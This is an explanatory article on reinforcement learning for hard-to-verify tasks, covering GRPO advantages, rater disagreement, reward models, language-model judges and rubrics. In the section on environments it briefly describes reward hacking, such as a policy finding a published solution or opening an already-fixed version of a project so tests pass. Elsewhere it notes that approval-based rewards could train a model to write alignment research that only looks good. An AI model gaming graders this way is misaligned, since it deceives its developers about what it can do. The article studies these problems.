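# Reinforcement Learning on Hard-to-Verify Tasks: Fuzzy Grading, Learned Representations and the Limits of Proxy Objectives

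## What is a hard-to-verify task, and how does reinforcement learning use a grader?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning after first training the network to predict ordinary text.

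Reinforcement learning works best where a computer program can assign the score, as with a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that comes with tests. No program can reliably score much of what people want from language models. A doctor's explanation to a worried patient, a research plan or a paragraph of prose can be better or worse, but nobody has a quick, easy check of success that everyone would accept. Researchers call such tasks hard to verify, or sometimes fuzzy. They make poor training material because of how the training loop uses scores.

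### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy generates several answers, often 8 or 16, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities. A *grader* then gives each answer a reward. For the mathematics problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that return 1 if the final answer matches the one on file and 0 if it doesn't. For an essay, it might be a second language model with instructions on what to look for. The training software then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the token probabilities, so that answers with higher rewards become slightly more probable and the others slightly less.

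The reward is the only information about quality in this loop. The policy gets no example of a good answer and no indication of which line of a proof is wrong.

Whether an answer counts as good depends on its neighbours. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath work of the Chinese company DeepSeek, measures each answer against the others that the policy gave to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers has rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the normalised advantage of answer $i$ is

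$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the mean. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage, so a weak sentence inside a winning answer gains along with the rest.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the first and fourth answers relative to the second and third. If all four attempts fail and earn 0, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. (The denominator is also zero, so in practice the software sets the advantage to zero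 or discards the group.) The same happens when all four attempts succeed, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards on prompts it always or never solves.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the size of the update between these extremes. When $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each right answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging over the group leaves a common factor of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which equals $\sigma$. The update is therefore $\sigma$ multiplied by a direction that leads away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success and 0 for no successes.

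That result follows from algebra alone. How often the zero case occurs depends on the data, and Bay and Yearick estimated this from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset. With groups of eight, the answers would be all correct or all wrong in 44% of groups, and the computing time spent on those groups would produce no learning.

Hard-to-verify tasks usually have finer scores than 1 and 0, and dividing by $\sigma$ can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. Suppose a grader gives four essays 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The advantages are roughly −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, the same as for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A developer would want this if the extra 0.1 reflects a better essay, but the push is just as strong if it reflects a quirk of the grader. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, would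 keep the small gap small, but it can't distinguish a better essay from a grader's quirk either.

### Environments and what their builders require

An *environment* is everything in this loop outside the model: the prompts, the actions available to the policy, and the grader. Environments for office work take more building than those for most mathematics problems, where the policy only has to write. An environment for spreadsheet skills might consist of a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a prompt to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the finished table with a reference solution. The same copy of the program can be used for hundreds of tasks.

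Reinforcement learning environments now have their own market, most of it private. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people about it for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. These people worked at environment start-ups, leading AI laboratories and newer laboratories, and half answered in calls and half in writing. Some of them sell environments, and the figures below are their estimates rather than audited prices.

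The interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward while the quality of the work stays the same or falls. A policy might search the web for a published solution or, in a coding task, open a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. The tests pass and the grader gives full marks, but the policy has practised none of the skills the task was meant to teach. One founder said guarding against this takes "many many iterations".

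On difficulty, several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which fits the arithmetic of GRPO. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 85% of the time, while a group of 64 contains at least one about 73% of the time. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible as written, unless a person has solved it without help. Builders may still keep some of these tasks, because the policy can learn to solve them later. One suggestion was to retire a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time.

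A single task typically costs 200 to 2,000 dollars, though especially complex software tasks occasionally cost as much as 20,000. Copying the website or product in which a task takes place costs extra, about 20,000 dollars for an ordinary website and, according to one interviewee, around 300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with an estimate from Mechanize, a company in this market, that training uses about 2,400 dollars of computing on each one. If that estimate is roughly right, a cheap task with a bad grader wastes more money on computing than was saved on building it.

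Mathematics and code came first because their graders are easy to supply. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes against a known answer or a test suite. Training on such rewards became common after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed that it could greatly improve reasoning. According to *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), those systems showed that habits such as backtracking and checking one's own work did not have to come from human demonstrations, because they emerged when training rewarded correct final answers. Programs can also supply the problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments in which a program both generates the problems and checks the answers. One produces a list of numbers to sort and compares the policy's answer with the output of a sorting program. Another checks a Sudoku grid against the rules, with no stored solution.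 Training a small model on all 400 raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 from continuing its original training with over three times the computing. Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three requirements for a task, which are that it can be restarted, that it can be attempted a great many times, and that each attempt can be rewarded automatically. A program that checks answers easily meets the third requirement, and it applies the same rule to every attempt.

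### Kinds of hard-to-verify task

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that AI systems have since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the record contains few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Wei himself remarks that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. The training mechanism is a more persuasive argument for the law, since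 reinforcement learning needs many scores and needs them to reflect the quality of the solutions.

A task can lack a good check for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but where success is hard to confirm. A finer division is useful because spending money makes only some of these tasks easier to check.

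Some tasks may also look uncheckable today only because no model has yet produced an attempt worth checking. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, describes asking 12 models from a three-year span to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing for an automatic check to grade.

The simplest kind of hard-to-verify task is one that takes a long time to check. Wei gives the example of an essay full of factual claims, where looking up every claim can take longer than writing the essay did. The criterion for success is still clear, and a researcher with enough time can determine whether each claim is supported. Developers can pay for that time, and they can also reduce it by doing much of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set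 of tests spares a reader from tracing a program line by line.

Some checks don't take much work but do take a long time. Wei observes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Money helps less here, because a larger trial gives a more precise answer but not an earlier one. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar example. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but if it is meant to improve AI systems, benchmark results eventually show whether it does. A developer can still grade such tasks by waiting for the final outcome or accepting an early sign in its place.

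The note, however, is mainly about outcomes that are too harmful to observe. Giving an untested drug to a patient provides very direct evidence of whether it works, but if it fails, the patient dies. Experiments in a dish are safe, but their results may not match what happens in a body. When the only direct test would be a catastrophe, spending more money or waiting longer won't provide the reward needed for training.

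Other tasks have no outcome to wait for, because competent judges disagree about what counts as success. For example, two experienced editors may carefully read two versions of a short story's opening paragraph and prefer different ones, even though neither has missed a fact the other could point out. Hiring twenty more editors would give a good estimate of how many favour each version, but no amount of spending would settle whether the developer should train the model towards editors' taste.

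Judges who agree on a verdict may still be unable to state their reasons, so agreement does not guarantee a usable check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. Senior engineers might well pick the same program as the best of ten, yet be unable to write rules that would lead a newcomer or a piece of software to the same choice. Developers can pay for individual verdicts and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts such verdicts. They cannot pay for the criteria needed for a rubric, a written list of points to check, because no one can state them.

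Other tasks are beyond the judge's competence. A person with no background in computer security can see whether an attack on a test system worked, but cannot tell whether the attacker's code is sound or easy to modify later, and would probably not think to ask. If a better expert exists, hiring that expert turns the task back into a costly one. For some work no such expert exists. The AI Security Institute note gives the example of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An advanced model might write alignment research that looks good to every human evaluator, and the direct way to find out whether it is good would be to build a far more capable system based on it. A reward based on the evaluators' approval would train the model to produce work that looks good to them, whether or not it is good.

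A single request often combines several of these difficulties. In a medical explanation, the factual claims are expensive to check, the effect on the patient's health may take months to appear, and two good doctors can disagree about how blunt to be. A developer who pays for fact-checking gets a reliable reward only for accuracy. Training on that reward will optimise accuracy, and will change how the explanation reads to a frightened patient only as a side effect.

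## Why does ambiguity make a task hard to train on?

A task is ambiguous when the request, the available evidence and the opinions of competent judges don't settle which of two answers is better. This can happen because judges disagree, because results arrive late, or because the criteria are unstated. Each problem makes the reward unreliable in a different way, so fixing one may not help with the others.

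### When the judges disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real dataset of raters disagreeing over response length. A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Suppose half of a panel wants short answers and half wants long ones, and each judge gives 1 to the preferred kind and 0 to the other. If the policy writes two short answers and two long ones, all four get a mean reward of 0.5. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing even though every judge had a clear preference. The same would happen if all four answers had failed.

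A developer who can't afford a panel of judges might draw one at random for each group of answers. A judge who likes brevity gives two short answers a 1 and two long ones a 0, and the update pushes the model towards short answers at full strength. The next judge's scores may push it equally hard the other way. These pushes cancel on average, so the developer pays for computing that moves the weights back and forth.

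A small majority changes the outcome. If 60% of the panel prefers short answers, the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A unanimous panel would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the steps would be a fifth the size of those from a unanimous panel, but they would still move the model towards short answers for everybody, including the 40% who wanted long ones.

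Reward models trained on comparisons have a similar problem. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $u$ and assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

An even split corresponds to equal scores, and an 80–20 split to a gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap depends on the share of people who preferred an answer, not on how much the choice mattered to them.

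*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users come from richer families, most of the feedback goes against mentioning the grant. With invented values of −1 for a richer student, whose time is wasted, and 10 for a poorer student, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. Yet the reward model scores it 1.39 points below leaving it out. Training on that score removes the information, which harms the students who needed it.

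They also proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about, its ranking of answers follows the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another answer. This averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "minority erasure".

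The split can also come from the raters' instructions rather than the raters themselves. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested them on answers to jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers, so dropping the helpfulness labels would not have solved the problem.

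At best, an evenly split panel produces no update. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on two datasets with several raters per comparison, the models scored one answer clearly higher on pairs where the raters disagreed, much as they did on pairs where the raters agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label didn't fix this. A policy trained on such scores would learn one group's preferences as if everyone shared them.

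### How often human raters agree

Developers usually measure disagreement by how often two raters pick the same answer. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, which meant it couldn't tell whether raters would have disagreed on them.

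Agreement of about 73% between raters limits how well any grader can score against their labels. Consider a perfect grader, meaning one that always picks the answer most raters prefer, tested against the labels of single raters. If every comparison splits the raters 84 to 16, two raters agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time, and the perfect grader matches 84% of the labels. If the raters are instead unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time, but the perfect grader matches only 73% of the labels because it can do no better than chance on the even splits.

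InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the labels from other contractors. The 72.4% is nearly perfect under the second assumption, but under the first, the models picked the minority's answer in about one comparison in six. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which assumption is true. A grader with better judgement than the raters would look worse than it is, because its measured accuracy would fall each time it caught a mistake that most of them had missed.

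People also agree least on the comparisons that reinforcement learning depends on most, because GRPO compares answers from a single policy, which are often close in quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning.

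Experts disagree too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional work from 44 occupations and asked experts in each occupation to compare the finished deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other doesn't. If chance agreement is about 50%, the grader exceeded chance by only about three quarters as much as the experts did.

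Written criteria leave room for disagreement too. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two answering at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of cases. They agreed more often than chance, but not nearly often enough to treat one physician's verdict as the truth.

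### When the verdict comes late

Some questions have a right answer that becomes known only long after any training run would have ended. The history of astronomy shows how long this can take and how little the early evidence may help.

In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax, but the stars were too far away for anyone to see it. Friedrich Bessel made the first successful measurement in 1838, generations after astronomers had correctly accepted a Sun-centred system.

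Suppose a developer in 1543, when Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory, had to decide whether to reward it or Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's, and it was not clearly simpler, because it too needed many extra circles to describe the planets' motions. It did explain naturally why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied that Venus should have phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, implied the same things. The strongest case for Copernicus's theory came from later work that built on it, above all Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers who took his side earlier relied on judgement that nobody has managed to turn into a scoring rule.

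A rule that succeeds in one case can fail in the next. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the difference, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory, turning 43 arcseconds per century more than predicted. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but in 1915 general relativity explained Mercury's motion without it. A grader trained on the Neptune case would have scored the Vulcan hypothesis highly. Failed searches for Vulcan need not have changed that score, since a defender of Newton's theory could always suppose that the planet was too small to see or hidden by dust.

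Most scientific work, however, consists of smaller tasks that resolve quickly. Astronomers could check Le Verrier's calculation with a telescope as soon as he had finished it. Barber and Denain mention "nanoGPT speedrunning" among the tasks already offered as environments. The policy tries to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, so the reward can be based on the training time. Many biological experiments also give results fairly soon, and developers can grade answers to questions about the past against what happened later.

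These quick tasks may be enough to make AI systems very useful to scientists, but they don't provide a reward for choosing between theories. Adjusting Ptolemy's circles to fit the latest observations was also a quick task, and each better fit would have earned a higher score. A policy trained this way would become excellent at Ptolemaic astronomy, but it would learn when to abandon the theory only if skill at quick tasks carries over to slow ones.

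### When nobody has written down the criterion

Experts often recognise quality that they can't describe, like the senior engineers choosing between programs, so the task statement leaves out part of the goal. Suppose a program's true quality is the average of its correctness, which the tests measure, and its ease of modification, which they don't. One program scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for ease of modification, so its quality is 0.55. Another scores 0.7 and 0.8, so its quality is 0.75. The grader measures only correctness, so if these two programs form a group, the worse one gets an advantage of +1 and the better one gets −1, no matter how many times the tests are run.

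A developer can write more criteria, but only for qualities that someone can state. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria because the rubrics listed objective checks, such as computed values and required fields. But raters can agree on whether work meets each criterion and still disagree on how good it is. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers independently, and only 46.7% of their pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other.

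Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't easily put into words. Even on the remaining tasks, experts considered style and appearance as well as correctness. Of the models tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance and GPT-5 for accuracy, so an expert's choice between them could depend on how much weight that expert privately gave to each quality. Judges of prose make the same kind of trade-off with even less to guide them.

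Sometimes a task is ambiguous because the prompt leaves out a fact about the user. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench prompts that a separate group of physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was unclearly worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical question itself was ambiguous and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Supplying a patient's age or current medication might therefore increase agreement more than rewording the rubric would. The effect is modest, though, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

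A reward model trained on the engineers' verdicts can learn a criterion that nobody has stated, but only if the engineers mostly agree and the training comparisons include programs that differ on that criterion.

### Is ambiguity only noise?

Developers often treat disagreement as noise. They assume that labels are correct apart from occasional random errors, which collecting more labels will average out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons recover the correct ranking if the random errors follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer.

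In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the roughly 78% we would expect if labellers and researchers all made independent slips at the same rate on every comparison. If they had been evenly split on some comparisons and unanimous on the rest, the majority vote would have gained nothing. Discussion helped more than voting, and researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although some may simply have given way to a colleague.

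In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, three graders with a background in tax law all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements. Yet the average of the human scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with an automated grader's scores over 59 evaluations. If the human scores had been pure noise, their average would not have correlated this well.

Other disagreements are stable. Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons on which raters disagreed and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the answers accounted for only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Still, a rater who prefers short answers will probably continue to prefer them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement,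 separates such systematic variation from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

Researchers need many raters per item, or repeated judgements by the same person, to tell carelessness from a settled difference of opinion. Most HealthBench cases had only two physicians, who would agree half the time by chance on a question that divides the profession evenly. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two causes of disagreement. They cite an earlier experiment in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies matched their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time, so the random part of the disagreement may be large. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each answer to open-ended prompts, whereas datasets typically have about three.

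More labels therefore correct for disagreement that comes from raters' mistakes. When raters' tastes differ, more labels only give a more precise measure of the split, and the developer still has to decide whose taste to train towards or let the user choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, even unlimited comparisons don't reveal which answer has the highest average benefit, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly each rater prefers one answer to the other.

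Unstated criteria also differ from noise, because more scores from a grader that ignores a criterion repeat the omission. More expert verdicts can help, but they do so by adding information missing from the task statement, not by cancelling errors.

Extra samples don't fix delay either, and more data can even support the wrong conclusion. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Supporters suggested that the weights might be simple fractions instead, but better measurements gave 35.46, which looked less like a simple fraction. More precise measurements made Prout's idea look worse until, about a century later, scientists realised that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, each close to a whole number.

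## How are open-ended answers turned into a training reward?

Training requires one number for each answer, even when people disagree about how good an essay or a medical explanation is. A developer can train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, ask an existing language model for an overall score, or write a rubric and have a language model check its criteria one by one. The choice affects where the standard for a good answer comes from. With a reward model, it comes from the raters' preferences; with an overall score, from the judging model, which assesses each answer afresh; and with a rubric, mostly from whoever wrote the criteria.

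### Reward models

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI's researchers built one for InstructGPT. They took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed its last layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

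The training data are pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section turns the gap between two scores into the probability of that choice, and training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the preferred answer has score $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

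Suppose a rater reads two explanations of a blood test and prefers the one in plain words. The untrained reward model scores the plain explanation 0.2 and the technical one 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score to 1.2 and lowers the second to −0.3, which brings the probability to 82% and the loss to 0.20. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.62 to 0.18. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and confidently therefore hardly change it.

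The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both would not change it, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own, and scores for answers to different prompts aren't comparable. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same prompt.

The number of pairs can also make a dataset look larger than it is. InstructGPT's raters compared several answers to each prompt, so many pairs had an answer in common. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through them, meaning that it fit the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

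After this training, the reward model can score any number of answers without a person reading them. Training a policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical. Its main inconvenience is that developers need new human comparisons whenever they change the goal. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) partly removed this need. They trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless using a language model's judgements and a short list of written principles, without any human labels of harmful answers. A developer could then change the goal by editing the list.

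### An overall score from a language model

Developers can skip the reward model and ask a language model to score each answer directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a typical version as a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They told the judging model that it was an expert evaluator and asked it for a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Researchers call this a Likert score, after the rating scales in questionnaires. This method needs no training data and works for any prompt.

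A scale of ten grades is coarse for a group of 16 answers. The grades within a group will often differ by only one point, and GRPO turns that difference into a large advantage even if the judge would not have deducted the point on a second reading.

A finer scale and repeated scoring reduce this kind of accident. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a judge score each answer 25 times from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. But averaging doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. In one example, a user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and the judge gave 100 to a correct translation and to a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. When the same judge scored the answers on separate criteria, including whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, the correct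 translation got 95.2 and the jumble got 0.

### Rubrics

A rubric fixes such criteria before the scoring starts. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The grader sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer fits the description and to 0 if it doesn't. A common way to combine the verdicts is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

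The numerator adds up the points and the denominator is the highest possible total.

Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old has had a fever since the morning and asks what to do. The table shows one answer scored against five invented criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer fit? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +5 | Yes | 5 |
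| Explains that the dose of a fever medicine depends on the child's weight or age | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Advises offering drinks often | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer earns 8 of 14 possible points, a reward of 0.57. Aspirin has a negative weight because in children it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. A second answer leaves out the dose, asks about other symptoms and doesn't mention aspirin, so it earns 10 points and a reward of 0.71. Training would favour the second answer, as most doctors would want.

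This result depends on the size of the penalty. At −2 the two answers would tie, and at −1 the one with aspirin would score higher. Gunjal and colleagues instructed language models to write rubrics with up to 5 points for an essential criterion but only −1 or −2 for a "pitfall". For training with a weighted sum, they replaced these numbers with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.9 for pitfalls, and reworded the pitfalls so that an answer earned the points by avoiding the mistake.

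Rewording a penalty as a reward makes no difference in GRPO. Awarding 4 points for not recommending aspirin, instead of deducting 4 for recommending it, adds 4 to every answer's total, so the advantages stay the same. But the sign of the score has to match the wording. One published sample rubric from the project correctly gives −1 to a medical answer that "does not mention" the risk of overcorrection. Another gives −1 to the criterion that a chemistry answer "must not" make a false assumption, so a literal grader would deduct a point from an answer that avoided the mistake.

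The best-known collection of rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, the medical test from the previous section. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A language model grades a chatbot's answer against the criteria for that conversation. The physicians only have to write the criteria once, and the grader can then apply them to as many answers as training requires.

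### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this by using rubrics as the reward in GRPO. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, graded them. The researchers built two datasets of about 20,000 questions each, one medical and one scientific, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

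Scale also held back 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained policies on other HealthBench prompts. It reported that a policy trained on overall scores got 0.2489 on the held-back conversations, while one trained on rubrics got 0.3194, which is 28% higher. The revised paper reports a wider gap, and its figures help separate two possible causes.

| What the grader produced | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
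|---|---|---|
| An overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The grader saw the reference answer itself in the top row, while in the bottom row a language model used it to write the rubric. Rubrics and reference answers each added about 8 points when used alone, and together they added 12. The gain from rubrics can't come entirely from a more capable model passing its medical knowledge to the grader. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader and also wrote the rubrics, without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%. Writing the criteria down first seems to have made its judgements more useful for training.

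The strongest version had the grader read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. This relies on the grader to weigh the criteria sensibly and makes the score harder to audit. Criteria written for each prompt did better than four generic criteria, such as conciseness and factual accuracy, applied to every prompt.

Changing the details of the rubrics made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because language models are poor at anticipating which mistakes are worth penalising. The mixed wording in the sample rubrics may be another reason. Small differences in these scores deserve little weight, since what appears to be the same set-up scored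 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

A larger concern is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so a policy that had learned this model's quirks would have scored higher on both. A later section discusses this problem. The researchers also tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a judge model. There, training on rubrics gave up to 7% higher accuracy in relative terms than training on overall scores. This gain was much smaller than the one on HealthBench, though multiple-choice questions test little of what a rubric rewards.

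Viswanathan and colleagues, in work done partly at Apple, compared rubrics with a trained reward model, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and had a 72-billion-parameter model score pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter one. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appeared, they averaged the program's result with the larger model's score. To get a clear signal, they kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which uses a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of scoring new attempts as the policy learns.

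| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Overall score from the same judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The overall-score judge was the same 72-billion-parameter model with nearly the same prompt, so the checklist probably explains most of the difference between those two rows. The paper's title overstates the results against the Skywork reward model. Checklists did better on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, but the reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use more ordinary requests. Part of its lead on AlpacaEval came from longer answers, but it still led by 41.5 to 37.1 after a correction for length.

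This pattern makes sense because a checklist extracted from an instruction covers what the user asked for, while a reward model can also learn qualities that raters like but nobody has written down. Those qualities matter more when the request is open-ended. These results therefore favour reward models, or at least give no reason to drop them, for the hardest kind of task, where judges recognise quality but can't describe it.

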